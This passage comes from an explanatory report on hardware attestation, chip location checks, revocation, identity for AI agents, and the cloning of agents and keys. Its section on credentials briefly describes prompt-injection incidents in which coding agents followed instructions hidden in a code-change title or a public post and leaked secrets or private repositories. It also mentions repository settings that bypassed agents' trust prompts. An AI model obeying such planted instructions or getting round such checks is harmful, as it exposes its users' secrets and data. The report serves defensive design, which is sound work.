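| Machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | Accepted, but the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | Rejected nine, accepted Reykjavik |
| NVIDIA V100 | 167 | Within 270 km | Rejected all 11 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 168 | Within 44 km | Rejected all 11 |

The first test reportedly rejected nine of 11 false locations, but the detailed results list only ten. The B200 test excluded a 169th server because it reported a physically impossible time. Its registered location was probably wrong. Nearer servers give tighter limits. The nearest one to the B200 received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which corresponds to a limit of 79 kilometres.

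A quick reply shows that something at that network address is nearby, because a host can delay its replies but can't make signals travel faster than physics allows. A slow reply may mean that the machine is distant, the network is congested or the host is deliberately waiting.

This matters for export control, where Alpay and Alpay cite proposals for restricted AI chips to prove that they are in approved countries, often using a key inside the chip. If a regulator's server is 50 kilometres from the approved site, a challenge and reply take at least 0.5 milliseconds. If the owner moves the chip 2,000 kilometres away and leaves a forwarding computer at the site, the extra journey adds at least 20 milliseconds. As long as the regulator requires that particular chip's signature, the chip can no longer prove that it is nearby. Forwarding the challenge to another approved chip won't help, because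 that chip has a different key.

An owner who extracts the key before moving the chip can defeat the same check, because the computer left behind can sign the challenge itself and answer on time. If a chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign, the regulator must allow another 500 kilometres unless it knows the signing time precisely and can subtract it. The regulator would also need a rule for slow answers, because treating every one as proof of smuggling would punish owners for network faults.

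### Fingerprints from timing

Alpay and Alpay also tested a way to recognise a chip without a stored key. A GPU contains many processing units, and their distances from different parts of its memory vary slightly. An ordinary program can measure how many clock cycles each unit takes to read from each part. The table of delays serves as the chip's fingerprint. A verifier stores this fingerprint when the rental begins and compares later measurements with it.

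The program reduces its measurements to a short summary. The "topology certificate" contains hashes of the summary, the program, its settings and the network evidence. Unlike the certificates described earlier, it has no issuer to vouch for the chip. The verifier checks the hashes and recalculates the result from the summary, so it doesn't need a GPU.

The fingerprint was very stable during six hours of heavy use on an RTX 5090. The median variation was 0.09 clock cycles, and the 358 measurements had almost identical patterns. Alpay and Alpay then compared that chip with an RTX PRO 6000. They took one set of delays from each of the 358 processing units on the two chips, and a classifier correctly identified which chip every set came from.

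The 100% accuracy comes from a test of only two chips, which were different products with different numbers of processing units and different amounts of cache memory. It is therefore weak evidence that the method would work in the example cluster, where the owner needs to distinguish 512 accelerators of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that they didn't test this and rely on earlier research for it, so their paper gives no rate of false matches or false alarms for chips of the same model.

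A second test, which identifies the type of chip the tenant has rented, is more immediately useful. The V100 showed one uniform memory area. The H200's 132 units split into two groups of 66, with a delay of 31 cycles for reading across the divide. The B200's 148 units split into two groups of 74, with a delay of 30 cycles. A tenant paying for a B200 could detect a V100 in its place. These results come from a few rented chips, so they don't show how much the pattern varies within each model.

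Alpay and Alpay's measurements don't fully support their claim that the fingerprint prevents relay in location checks. They argue that a substitute chip would produce the wrong pattern, but a nearby computer could answer the timing messages while the GPU itself produced the fingerprint in another country. Each B200 fingerprint took about 2.5 seconds, while the network replies took as little as 0.79 milliseconds and came from an open network port, not from the GPU. Hashing the two results together prevents later changes to either one but doesn't show that they came from the same place.

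A host that has seen the correct table of delays could also fake the fingerprint by altering the tenant's program to return those numbers, since an ordinary rented machine doesn't protect the tenant from its host. The method is most useful against a careless provider or a reseller who substitutes cheaper hardware. Alpay and Alpay say that attestation is stronger where the hardware offers it.

### What revocation can repair

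Revocation works best when one key has leaked and the issuer knows which one. The Intel key that Chuang and colleagues extracted belongs to a single machine, so revoking its certificate would invalidate reports based on it without affecting other machines. Such a leak is hard to detect, because extraction needn't leave any sign in the reports and a careful thief would copy the measurements of approved software. Verifiers might notice the same processor identity in use at two sites, but only if they compare records.

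After a confirmed theft from node 17, the owner would need to do four things:

1. Remove the node from the cluster as described earlier, and ask the processor's maker to revoke its certificate.
2. Replace all the passwords, keys and other secrets that services gave the node after the theft could have happened.
3. Reset the processor so that it generates a new identity, and enrol that identity.
4. Find out how the thief reached the machine, since he could otherwise extract the new key too.

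Intel's ownership endorsements would help with the third step. The Ritual engineer explains that a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, which makes endorsements of the old one invalid. A thief could still sign reports under the old identity, but those reports would no longer match a current endorsement.

The sample result in Kostal and colleagues' draft is valid for eight hours, so a service that checked only the expiry time could accept the old identity for hours after a revocation. The same sample lists the Intel platform as out of date, with two security advisories, yet its overall status is "affirming". Although the sample is only an illustration, it shows why tenant A should set its own rules for the detailed findings. Both the draft's format and NVIDIA's own results include a field for the revocation reason, so a verifier can treat a stolen key differently from a withdrawn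 firmware version.

Revocation can't fix a weakness shared by a whole generation of processors. Intel can normally mark a flawed version as out of date until owners install an update, but no update can change the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits. Marking every affected processor as untrusted would permanently exclude even those in well-guarded buildings. Verifiers instead have to decide which locations to accept.

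Revocation also can't protect data that an attacker has already read. Chuang and colleagues studied Secret, a blockchain network whose validators all share one master key. They extracted a node's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without the processor's attestation key. Revoking that node's certificate wouldn't make the master key secret again. The network could choose a new master key for future data, but anyone with the old key and copies of the old encrypted data could still read that data.

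Revocation is the wrong remedy for the borrowed NVIDIA report because nobody stole that GPU's key. Revoking the GPU's certificate would disable genuine hardware whose owner may not have known about the relay, and the attacker could borrow a report from another GPU.

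## What an AI agent's identity names

A device identity key belongs to one chip, but an agent's name can refer to several things. When the file store receives a request labelled "tenant B, indexer 3", the label could refer to a model, a program, one running copy of that program, the company that runs it or the person it is working for. What the label refers to determines what the file store can control and what an investigator can learn from its logs.

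### Five things the name could refer to

- *The model weights.* These are the numbers that a model learned in training. A hash of the file that contains them identifies them exactly.
- *The program and prompt.* The program calls the model, runs tools and saves results. The prompt contains the agent's standing instructions. A hash can identify these too.
- *The running instance.* This is one copy of the program, with its own memory and task, from the moment it starts until it stops.
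- *The operator.* This is the organisation that runs the agent, here tenant B.
- *The principal.* This is the person or organisation the agent is acting for. If an analyst at tenant B asks the indexer to sort her files, she is the principal.

The model's weights are often on a different machine from the rest of the agent. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an internet draft, defines an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) that repeatedly sends information to a language model and uses the output to choose its next action. The draft is known as AIMS, after the "Agent Identity Management System" it describes. Under AIMS, the model is a separate service that the agent logs in to, so the agent's identity doesn't cover the model.

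### Upgrades, moves and multiple copies

Three ordinary events show how the candidates differ:

| What the identifier names | Tenant B upgrades the model | The agent moves from node 17 to node 18 | One program runs as 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Changes | Stays the same | One name, shared with every other agent that uses the model |
| Program and prompt | Stays the same | Stays the same | One name |
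| Running instance | Stays the same unless the program restarts | Usually changes, because the program restarts | 1,000 names |
| Operator | Stays the same | Stays the same | One name, shared with all of tenant B's other agents |
| Principal | Stays the same | Stays the same | One name if they all work for one person, otherwise up to 1,000 |

Suppose tenant B upgrades the indexer's model. If the identifier names the weights, the file store will refuse the indexer until someone updates the rules. If it names the program, the file store will still accept the indexer, even though the new model may behave quite differently. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same (Biometric Update, *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*). An attacker could also do this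 on purpose. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who builds up a good reputation for an agent and then secretly substitutes a malicious model.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes one remedy, a short-lived identity tied to the signature of the agent's current code and model, which services check at every critical operation. This would expose a substitution, but a harmless update would also change the identity, much as patching firmware changes a chip's key under DICE. A hash also doesn't show how much has changed, since compressing the weights to save memory alters it as completely as replacing the model. If tenant B rents its model from another company, it can't hash the weights and has to rely on that company's word about which version it is using.

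Keeping the name stable and attaching the details that change is more practical. Kasselman and colleagues allow a credential to carry extra attributes, which could include the model version. The file store could then admit the indexer only if it runs one of three approved models. After an upgrade to an unapproved model, the file store would refuse the indexer, but the log would still show a continuous history under the same name.

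To move an agent from node 17 to node 18, most systems stop the copy on node 17, start another on node 18 and load the saved memory. The process is new, but it continues the same task with the same information. An investigator would want to know both facts, so the log needs a task number as well as an instance name.

When 1,000 copies of an agent are running, only an instance name distinguishes one copy from another. But an administrator can't write a separate access rule for each of 1,000 copies that may all stop within a minute. The access rule therefore has to refer to something the copies share, such as the program, while the log records the individual copy.

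### Audit, access and blame

Suppose one of the 1,000 indexers deletes 40,000 of tenant B's files. Tenant B will want to know what happened, whether the file store should have allowed it, and who is responsible.

| Identifier | Audit: what did this? | Access: should the request succeed? | Blame: who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Shows which model was in use, so tenant B can look for the same fault elsewhere | Lets the file store refuse unapproved models | Points to the model's developer, if the model was at fault |
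| Program and prompt | Shows which code and instructions the agent was running | Suits most rules, because permissions usually depend on the job | Points to whoever wrote or approved them |
| Running instance | Identifies the copy, and so what it had read and stored | Lets the owner stop one copy and leave 999 running | Identifies nobody by itself |
| Operator | Shows only that the agent was one of tenant B's | Too broad, because all tenant B's agents would have the same access | Points to the company that has a contract with the cluster's owner |
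| Principal | Shows whose request started the task | Can keep the agent away from files that the person may not open | Points to the person, if they asked for the deletion |

No single identifier answers all three questions, so some requests need to carry more than one. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent should always have its own identity, which is enough when it is doing a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets from every customer. When the agent is doing a task for one person, he says, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and that person are allowed to do.

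Thakker rules out letting the agent log in as the person, because nobody could then tell the agent's actions apart from the person's. In August 2026, NIST similarly said that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

The standards that Booth and colleagues are considering for agents include the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which gives cryptographic identities to running software. SPIRE is a widely used program that implements it. A SPIFFE identifier has two main parts: a trust domain, which is the set of systems that share an issuer, and a path within that domain. In the example cluster, the trust domain might be "example-cluster" and the path "/tenant-b/indexer".

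SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on each node. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) Tenant B's indexer would get its identity on node 17 like this:

1. An administrator registers a rule on the server. It says that any process on node 17 that runs a particular container image under tenant B's account may use the name "/tenant-b/indexer".
2. The helper on node 17 proves which machine it is on. It might do so with an owner-issued certificate whose key is in the node's TPM. The server then gives the helper a certificate of its own.
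3. The server sends the helper the rules that apply to node 17. The helper generates a key pair for the indexer's name, and the server signs a certificate for it.
4. The indexer starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It doesn't present a password or any other secret.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, and looks up its account, program file and container image.
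6. If these match the rule, the helper gives the indexer the certificate, the private key and the roots it needs to check other programs' certificates.
7. The indexer uses the certificate to connect to the file store by mutual TLS. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it expires.

The indexer's files therefore don't need to contain a secret. If someone copies them to a computer outside the cluster, no helper there can obtain a certificate for the copy. But a copy started on node 17, under tenant B's account and from the same image, would pass every check.

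Every step after step 2 depends on the node being secure. An intruder who controls node 17's operating system can give the helper false information about which process is making a request, or steal the keys of every program that runs there. The intruder can't get identities registered only for other nodes, because the server doesn't send those to node 17. The server is a more valuable target, since anyone with its signing key could create any identity in the trust domain.

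The checks also miss parts of the agent. The container image may include the program and a stored prompt, but not a prompt that the indexer downloads after it starts. As Ramil and colleagues point out, SPIFFE identifies the running node or container, but doesn't show which weights the model uses or whether the agent is behaving as expected.

SPIRE's defaults also make it harder to tell the 1,000 instances apart. Copies that match one rule get the same name, and copies on the same node normally share a key and certificate too. If the indexers were spread over all 64 nodes under a single name, they would have at most 64 keys at any one time. An owner who wants to distinguish the copies has to register each one separately as it starts, which software can do automatically.

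### The question of hardware

In their February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether agent identities should be "tied to specific hardware, software, or organizational boundaries", and how anyone would enforce this. Tying an identity to hardware could mean that the agent's name belongs to one machine, or only that its private key can't leave the chip that holds it. If the name belonged to node 17, it would stop working when the agent moved to node 18. If only the key were locked inside node 17, the agent could keep its name after the move, because node 18 could generate a new key and the issuer could certify it under the same name.

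SpruceID (2026), a company that sells digital identity software, proposed that an agent should have a lasting identity anchored to its hardware, software and owner, with short-lived permissions limited to one task. The lasting identity would give investigators a stable name to search for, but the agent would need a new hardware anchor each time it moved to different hardware.

#### AIMS: hardware is optional

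Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials for agents and require every credential to have an expiry date. They say that storing keys in a TPM or a similar component makes theft less likely, but they don't require it. Each agent must have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier.

The best argument for this position is that it works on machines companies already have. An agent may run for a few seconds on a rented server where the tenant has no access to a security chip. Requiring one would exclude that agent or encourage its operator to go back to API keys. AIMS also lets an issuer demand more evidence where the risk is higher. For example, it might accept one signal, such as the container image, for an agent that reads public documents, but require a report from a trusted execution environment before certifying an agent that handles payments.

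The main objection is that an intruder who controls the node can copy a key from ordinary memory, and an hour may be long enough to download everything tenant B has stored. The file store also can't verify that a chip protected the key unless the issuer records this in the credential, which is optional under AIMS. One of SPIFFE's three credential formats, the JWT-SVID, is weaker still because, as Kasselman and colleagues note, it is a bearer token.

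The rule of one identifier per agent also leaves open whether 1,000 copies of the indexer count as one agent or 1,000, so two companies could both follow the rule and keep very different logs.

Kasselman and colleagues published this version in July 2026. The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. It is still a work in progress, so these rules could change.

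#### The Agent Authenticator: keys stay in hardware

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) starts from passkeys, which let people log in with a private key held on a phone or computer. A passkey works only with the website it was created for, and the browser checks which website that is. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because a person has to touch the device for each login.

Ganesan's design splits the work between three components. The agent, including the model and everything it starts, is untrusted. The runtime is the software that launches the agent and controls its network connections. The authenticator is a separate program that holds the keys in secure hardware and makes signatures. If indexer 3 wants to read a file, the process is:

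1. The indexer asks to read the file.
2. The runtime connects to the file store and gets the service's true address from the TLS connection.
3. The authenticator checks that the address and the action are within limits that a person approved in advance.
4. It signs the file store's challenge, the address and the requested action with a key that works only for this agent and this service.
5. The file store checks the signature and issues a short-lived token tied to the same key.

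If a malicious document causes the indexer to contact a false file store, the indexer can't present the false address as the real one, because the runtime supplies the address. The authenticator also has no key for the false service.

Services also learn how well the key is protected. The authenticator converts each manufacturer's evidence into one of four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the key is | Examples |
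|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, AWS Nitro |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, while the agent runs on an ordinary system | A TPM, Apple's Secure Enclave |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | A cloud provider's workload credential |
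| AL0 | In ordinary software | A key in a file |

A service can then set a rule such as "publishing software requires AL2 and a person's approval" without understanding every chip maker's reports. When an agent moves from a laptop to the cloud, it gets a new key there, and the old one stays on the laptop.

The case for this design rests on how often attackers steal ordinary credentials. Ganesan cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. If those credentials had been keys in secure hardware, the packages could not have copied them. He reviews five incidents in all and judges that the design would have blocked three and limited the damage in the other two. He based these judgements on incident reports and did not test them.

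The main objection is that nobody has built the complete system. If 1,000 indexers each used two services, the design would need 2,000 keys, and Ganesan has no measurements showing whether the hardware could keep up. The authenticator also can't reliably recognise the agent on an ordinary computer, because most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. It checks whether it launched the program, but someone with administrator access can defeat that check.

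Ganesan excludes physical attacks, but an attacker with a key stolen as in TEE.fail could forge the evidence for AL3. A service that doesn't know the server's location shouldn't assume that AL3 is safer than AL2 against someone who can open the server.

AIMS and the Agent Authenticator differ mainly on whether the agent's own key needs hardware protection and whether the service can require that protection. A company could follow AIMS and still keep every agent's key in a chip. SPIRE can also tie agents to hardware indirectly, if the node uses its TPM to identify itself in step 2. For the example cluster, this indirect protection is probably enough for an agent that reads documents, but an agent that can delete backups or release software justifies the extra cost of its own hardware key.

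#### Decentralised identifiers: no shared issuer

AIMS relies on an issuer within each trust domain, but a decentralised identifier (DID) doesn't need one. Whoever sets up the agent generates a key pair and creates an identifier linked to the public key. A public registry, often a blockchain, records the identifier and its current key.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, apply this to agents that have no previous relationship. Suppose tenant A's planning agent wants to check a search agent from an unrelated company:

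1. A controller, the party that sets up the search agent, generates its keys and registers its DID.
2. An issuer checks facts about the search agent, such as who owns it, and signs a credential stating them.
3. The planning agent sends a nonce. The search agent signs it together with the credential.
4. The planning agent looks up the search agent's public key in the registry and checks the signatures.
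5. It also asks for evidence of the search agent's current condition, such as its context and workload, because the credential may be out of date.

The identifier doesn't depend on a cloud company, so the search agent can keep it when it moves. The agent can also replace its key by using the old key to sign an update to the public record. Ramil and colleagues argue that central issuers suit agents poorly because agents can be copied and shut down at machine speed, across companies that don't trust each other or share a registrar.

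The main objection is that a DID doesn't show which person or organization controls it. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, so one dishonest operator could hold a thousand DIDs. To learn that an agent belongs to tenant B, a service still needs a credential from an issuer it trusts. Xu and colleagues assume that the controller and the issuer act correctly, so "self-managed" identity still depends on other parties.

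Speed and cost matter too. On an Ethereum test network, Xu and colleagues measured delays of seconds and transaction fees below one US dollar. If registering an agent cost 10 cents, for example, registering 1,000 instances would cost $100 each time they started, and some might finish their work before they were registered. The standards are also young. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents had reached final status, although companies often use such standards while they are still drafts.

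DIDs would add little inside the example cluster, because the owner can already issue certificates that all three tenants accept. They are more useful between organisations that can't agree on who should issue names but can agree on a few issuers for particular facts.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials or to any credentials for the agent's tools. A language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, and an attacker can hide instructions in a document (prompt injection). If an API key is in the same stream, the attacker can tell the model to include the key in a search query or a public comment.

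In one of the 2026 incidents that Ganesan reviews, an attacker put instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Several coding agents followed them and leaked secrets from their environment through the site that hosted the code.

To follow the rule, the program around the model has to handle the credentials. If the model outputs "read report 12", the program checks that the indexer may read it, adds the credential, sends the request, and returns only the report to the model. Ganesan also keeps credentials that can obtain new access out of the entire agent process, since any program the agent starts might otherwise read them.

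The program should also decide when to authenticate. If the model decides, an attacker's message might lead it to skip a check. Ganesan describes coding agents whose safeguards ran inside the agent, where settings files in a code repository could bypass the prompts asking users whether to trust that repository.

A common way to keep credentials out of an agent is to send its requests through a proxy that adds them. Thakker warns that a proxy can make matters worse if it adds credentials to any request the agent makes, because a hijacked agent can then use them just by sending a request. One credential shared by every agent behind the proxy has the same drawback as a shared API key. He recommends that the proxy check the calling agent's identity, request a short-lived credential for that call alone, and send it only to approved destinations.

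Even a well-designed proxy can't prevent misuse of access the agent legitimately has. In a 2025 incident, a malicious post in a public code repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository its user could open. Narrower permissions would have helped, but hiding the token from the model would not have, because the attacker didn't need to see it.

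### Current practice and government plans

Most of these proposals are well ahead of what agents use today. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for programs to offer agents files, search or other services. Ganesan cites a 2025 count of 5,205 open-source MCP servers by Astrix Security, a security vendor. In that count, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or similar long-lived tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

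Astrix has a commercial interest in the problem, and a count of published servers gives an abandoned project the same weight as a popular one. The figures therefore don't show what share of agent traffic uses static keys. They do fit with a count by another vendor, GitGuardian, which Ganesan also cites. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them were valid. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because the keys last a long time, are hard to replace and don't identify the agent.

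NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, as saying that more respondents favoured adapting existing standards than making more radical changes. NIST has also widened the project from agents inside companies to include consumer agents.

On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises their main requirements:

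- Each agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and others can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes are higher.
- The system keeps what the agent is allowed to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- The agent can't alter the record of its actions, and any tampering with that record is detectable.

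These requirements cover audit, access and blame, and they favour giving the agent its own name and a link to a responsible party. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans to test possible solutions and publish a practical guide with example systems.

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said that the government had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity across agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) describes what he wants as a digital birth certificate for agents, people and devices. His office planned to begin testing identity tools that autumn.

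A birth certificate suits an agent that one agency creates, registers and runs for years. It could record who launched the agent and when, which would help assign blame. But it would not record a model upgrade a year later, and an agency that started 1,000 copies would have to decide whether to issue one certificate for all of them or one for each.

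## Copied agents and copied keys

If a copy of tenant B's indexer has everything the original had, including its keys, the file store can't tell the two apart by testing what they know.

### The copying argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's whole state is data: its model, program, instructions, memory and stored credentials.
2. Anyone who can read data can copy it exactly.
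3. If the state contains a secret, the copy contains the same secret.
4. So no secret that the agent carries can distinguish it from its copy.

For a challenge r, an agent calculates its answer from r and its own state:

- answer = F(state, r)

A copied agent starts from the same state as the original, so its answer passes the same check. A longer key or an extra password doesn't help, because the copy has those too.

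In ordinary software, an agent's state is data. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy a container image, a saved model or an API key indefinitely, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. A design in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) ties an agent's key to its model weights, so that the key works only with that model. But weights are also data, and someone who copies both the key and the weights has a matching pair. The paper assumes that something outside the design stores the key safely.

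Exact copying is routine in cloud computing. To save startup time, a cloud company can start a virtual machine once, save its memory, and launch later copies from that snapshot. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that restoring a snapshot at Amazon Web Services can take as little as 4 milliseconds. Nobody can exactly copy an unknown quantum state, and *The Quantum State Continuity Problem and Temporal Enforcement Against Fork Attacks* (2026) explores a defence based on quantum states. Today's agents run on ordinary data, so this limit on copying doesn't protect them.

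Whether copying an agent also copies its keys depends on how much someone copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes between copying the weights alone, the weights and system prompt, and the agent's entire conversation. The weights alone contain no credentials. Copying the agent's files also copies any API keys stored in them, and a snapshot of its memory includes keys that the program had loaded but never saved. Brooker and colleagues added a feature to Linux that lets a program mark parts of its memory for erasure before a snapshot. This protects secrets from careless copying, but an attacker who controls the operating system can skip the erasure.

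The argument applies only at the moment of copying. Afterwards the two agents receive different messages, and a service could give only one of them a new secret. But if the copy asks first, it gets the secret. Later differences can therefore show that two agents exist, but not which one tenant B authorised.

### Keeping the key outside the agent

An agent's key can be kept outside its state in a separate signer, which can be a chip such as node 17's TPM or a signing service on another machine. The agent can request signatures but never sees the key. A thief who copies indexer 3 to his own server then gets its instructions and memory but can't answer the file store's challenge.

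The signing service has to recognise the agent. If indexer 3 logs in with a password from its own files, a copy of indexer 3 has that password too and can log in the same way. The service therefore needs evidence from outside the agent, such as an attestation report from the node or the operating system's record of which process sent the request.

| Where the key is | A copy on the thief's server | A second copy on node 17 |
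|---|---|---|
| In the agent's files | Can sign | Can sign |
| In node 17's TPM | Can't sign | Can sign if the operating system lets it use the TPM |
| In a signing service that checks the node | Can't sign | Can sign, because it is on the right node |
| In a signing service that checks a password | Can sign if it has the password | Can sign |

The right-hand column shows what a hardware key does not prevent. Two copies of an agent on node 17 can both get signatures, because the signer can't distinguish between requests from the same program on the same machine. The launch check in Ganesan's authenticator would exclude a copy that someone else started, unless that person administers the node.

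Keeping keys out of files also prevents a simpler theft, in which someone finds a key without copying the agent. Ganesan cites the vendor GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. GitGuardian also reported an 81% rise in leaked secrets for AI services. The company has a commercial interest in the problem. Its total covers all kinds of software, not just agents, and counts exposed secrets rather than break-ins.

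### Copies inside protected enclaves

A trusted execution environment prevents the host from reading the agent's memory, but this may not solve the problem on node 17. Researchers have studied this most closely in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects a single program in an area called an enclave.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of copying. Live cloning duplicates a running program with its memory. SGX limits this by design, because the processor prevents one enclave from using another's encrypted memory pages. Non-live cloning starts a second enclave from the same program and saved files. SGX stops this across machines but not on the same machine, because an enclave encrypts its saved data with a key that depends on the processor.

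Enclaves that run the same program on one machine have the same identity and the same key for saved data. If a tenant checks one enclave and gives it a secret to save, every clone on that machine can read the saved secret. Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot tell the clones apart.

Suppose tenant B runs a purchasing agent in an enclave on node 17 with a budget of $1,000. The agent saves its remaining balance to disk after each purchase. A dishonest host could cheat like this:

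1. The host starts two enclaves from the same saved file, so both begin with $1,000.
2. It sends one order for $1,000 to the first enclave and another to the second.
3. Each enclave checks its own balance, approves the order and saves a balance of zero.

The agent has spent $2,000. The host never read its memory or changed its program, and both enclaves would pass attestation. Briongos and Soriente (2023) note in *No Forking Way* that both enclaves have to be running between two updates of the saved state for this to happen. If the second enclave started after the first had saved its new balance, and loaded that latest file, its balance would be zero.

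Briongos and colleagues examined 72 proposed SGX applications and found 14 that were open to cloning attacks. Eleven had no protection. The other three used a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase, to detect old saved data, but an attacker could still clone them. Databases were vulnerable most often (9 of 14). A host could connect two users to separate clones of one database, so neither user would see the other's changes.

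The applications came from published lists of SGX projects, and the team left out those without adequate documentation, so the proportion doesn't show how many services in commercial use have the flaw. SGX is also only one kind of trusted execution environment, but according to *Chimera* (2026), such environments in general still don't guarantee that a restarted program will resume from its latest state.

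An enclave can try to detect its own clones. With Briongos and Soriente's CloneBuster, each enclave repeatedly fills certain parts of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and times how long it takes to read the data back. If a clone is doing the same, the two keep pushing each other's data out of the cache, and the enclave can detect the clone from the resulting delays. In tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.999 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and slowed applications by at most 4%. It can also allow a set number of clones and raise an alarm only above that number, but it can't detect a clone on another machine.

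### Four ways to limit a copy

#### A signature counter

Each signature can include a counter that must be higher than the last one the service accepted. Passkeys can do this, and Ganesan's design requires it. Suppose someone copies indexer 3 together with its key when the counter stands at 100:

1. The copy signs a request with 101. The file store accepts it and records 101.
2. The original, whose counter also stood at 100, signs its next request with 101.
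3. The file store refuses the request because 101 isn't higher than 101.

The file store now has evidence that two holders are using the key, but it refused the original. *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter*, a discussion at W3C, the web's main standards body, quotes the passkey standard as saying that a counter mismatch doesn't show whether the clone or the original acted. The discussion also raises harmless causes, such as two requests arriving in the wrong order.

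Refusing the request isn't enough, because the refused party will just increase its counter and try again, as ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) explains. In the example, the file store accepts the original's signature with 102 and rejects the copy's next attempt with 102, so the copy tries 103. Both carry on with occasional errors. *Signature counters* therefore recommends locking the account and investigating. Shibboleth, a login software project, repeats the passkey standard's milder advice to treat the mismatch as one factor in a risk score.

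Locking the account stops the original as well as the copy, so anyone with a copied key could deliberately put indexer 3 out of service. The counter also gives no warning until both holders have used the key. If the original signs once an hour and the copy sends 10 requests a second, the copy could make up to 36,000 requests before the original signs again.

ImperialViolet describes sites that treat a counter mismatch as a temporary error, and reports no known case of a counter catching an attack. Bradley (2021) calls the counter imperfect but the best clone detector available for passkeys. Passkeys synced between devices don't use it, because every device would have to keep the same up-to-date count. Tenant B would have the same difficulty with 1,000 indexers sharing one key.

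A counter detects a copied key but not a copied agent. If two copies of indexer 3 on node 17 use the same TPM, and the TPM keeps the counter, one copy gets 101 and the other gets 102, so the file store receives a normal sequence. The SIM test described earlier likewise detects two cards with the same key, but not two programs using one card.

#### A one-hour credential

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works. Suppose indexer 3's certificate is valid from 10:00 to 11:00, and a thief copies it with its private key at 10:20. He can use it for 40 minutes, long enough to download 2,400 gigabytes at 1 gigabyte a second. A five-minute certificate would limit him to 300 gigabytes, but for a thousand agents the issuer would have to handle 288,000 renewals a day, compared with 24,000 for one-hour certificates.

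The limit fails if the thief can renew the credential. If indexer 3 needs only its old key to get a new certificate, the copy can get one too, and the theft can continue indefinitely. The limit also fails if the file store keeps a connection open after the certificate expires. Replacing a credential early may not end the theft immediately. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) has the issuer revoke the old credential after a short grace period, during which a stolen copy would still work.

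#### One lease per identifier

A registry can let only one agent use a name at a time by issuing a lease, a temporary exclusive right to the name:

1. At 10:00, indexer 3 on node 17 asks for the lease on its name and sends a public key. The matching private key is in the node's TPM.
2. The registry issues lease 7, which is tied to that key and lasts five minutes.
3. At 10:02, a copy on node 30 asks for the same name with a key of its own. The registry refuses and reports the attempt.
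4. At 10:04, indexer 3 renews the lease.

If the copy had requested the lease first, the registry would have refused the original. The lease allows only one holder but doesn't ensure that the holder is the original.

The file store also has to check the lease number. Suppose indexer 3 freezes at 10:08, its lease expires at 10:09, and a replacement gets lease 8. Indexer 3 may then resume and send a request it prepared under lease 7. The file store should record that it has received lease 8 and refuse any request with a lower number.

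The private key for the lease must not be part of the agent's state. If it were, copying the agent would also copy the key, and both agents could present lease 7 while the registry recorded only one holder. Two copies on node 17 could also both present the lease if they share a TPM.

Tenant B may also want to run 1,000 indexers at once, and each would need its own name and lease. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an identity for each running instance and a registry that records whether an agent is active or revoked, but its guidance doesn't include exclusive leases.

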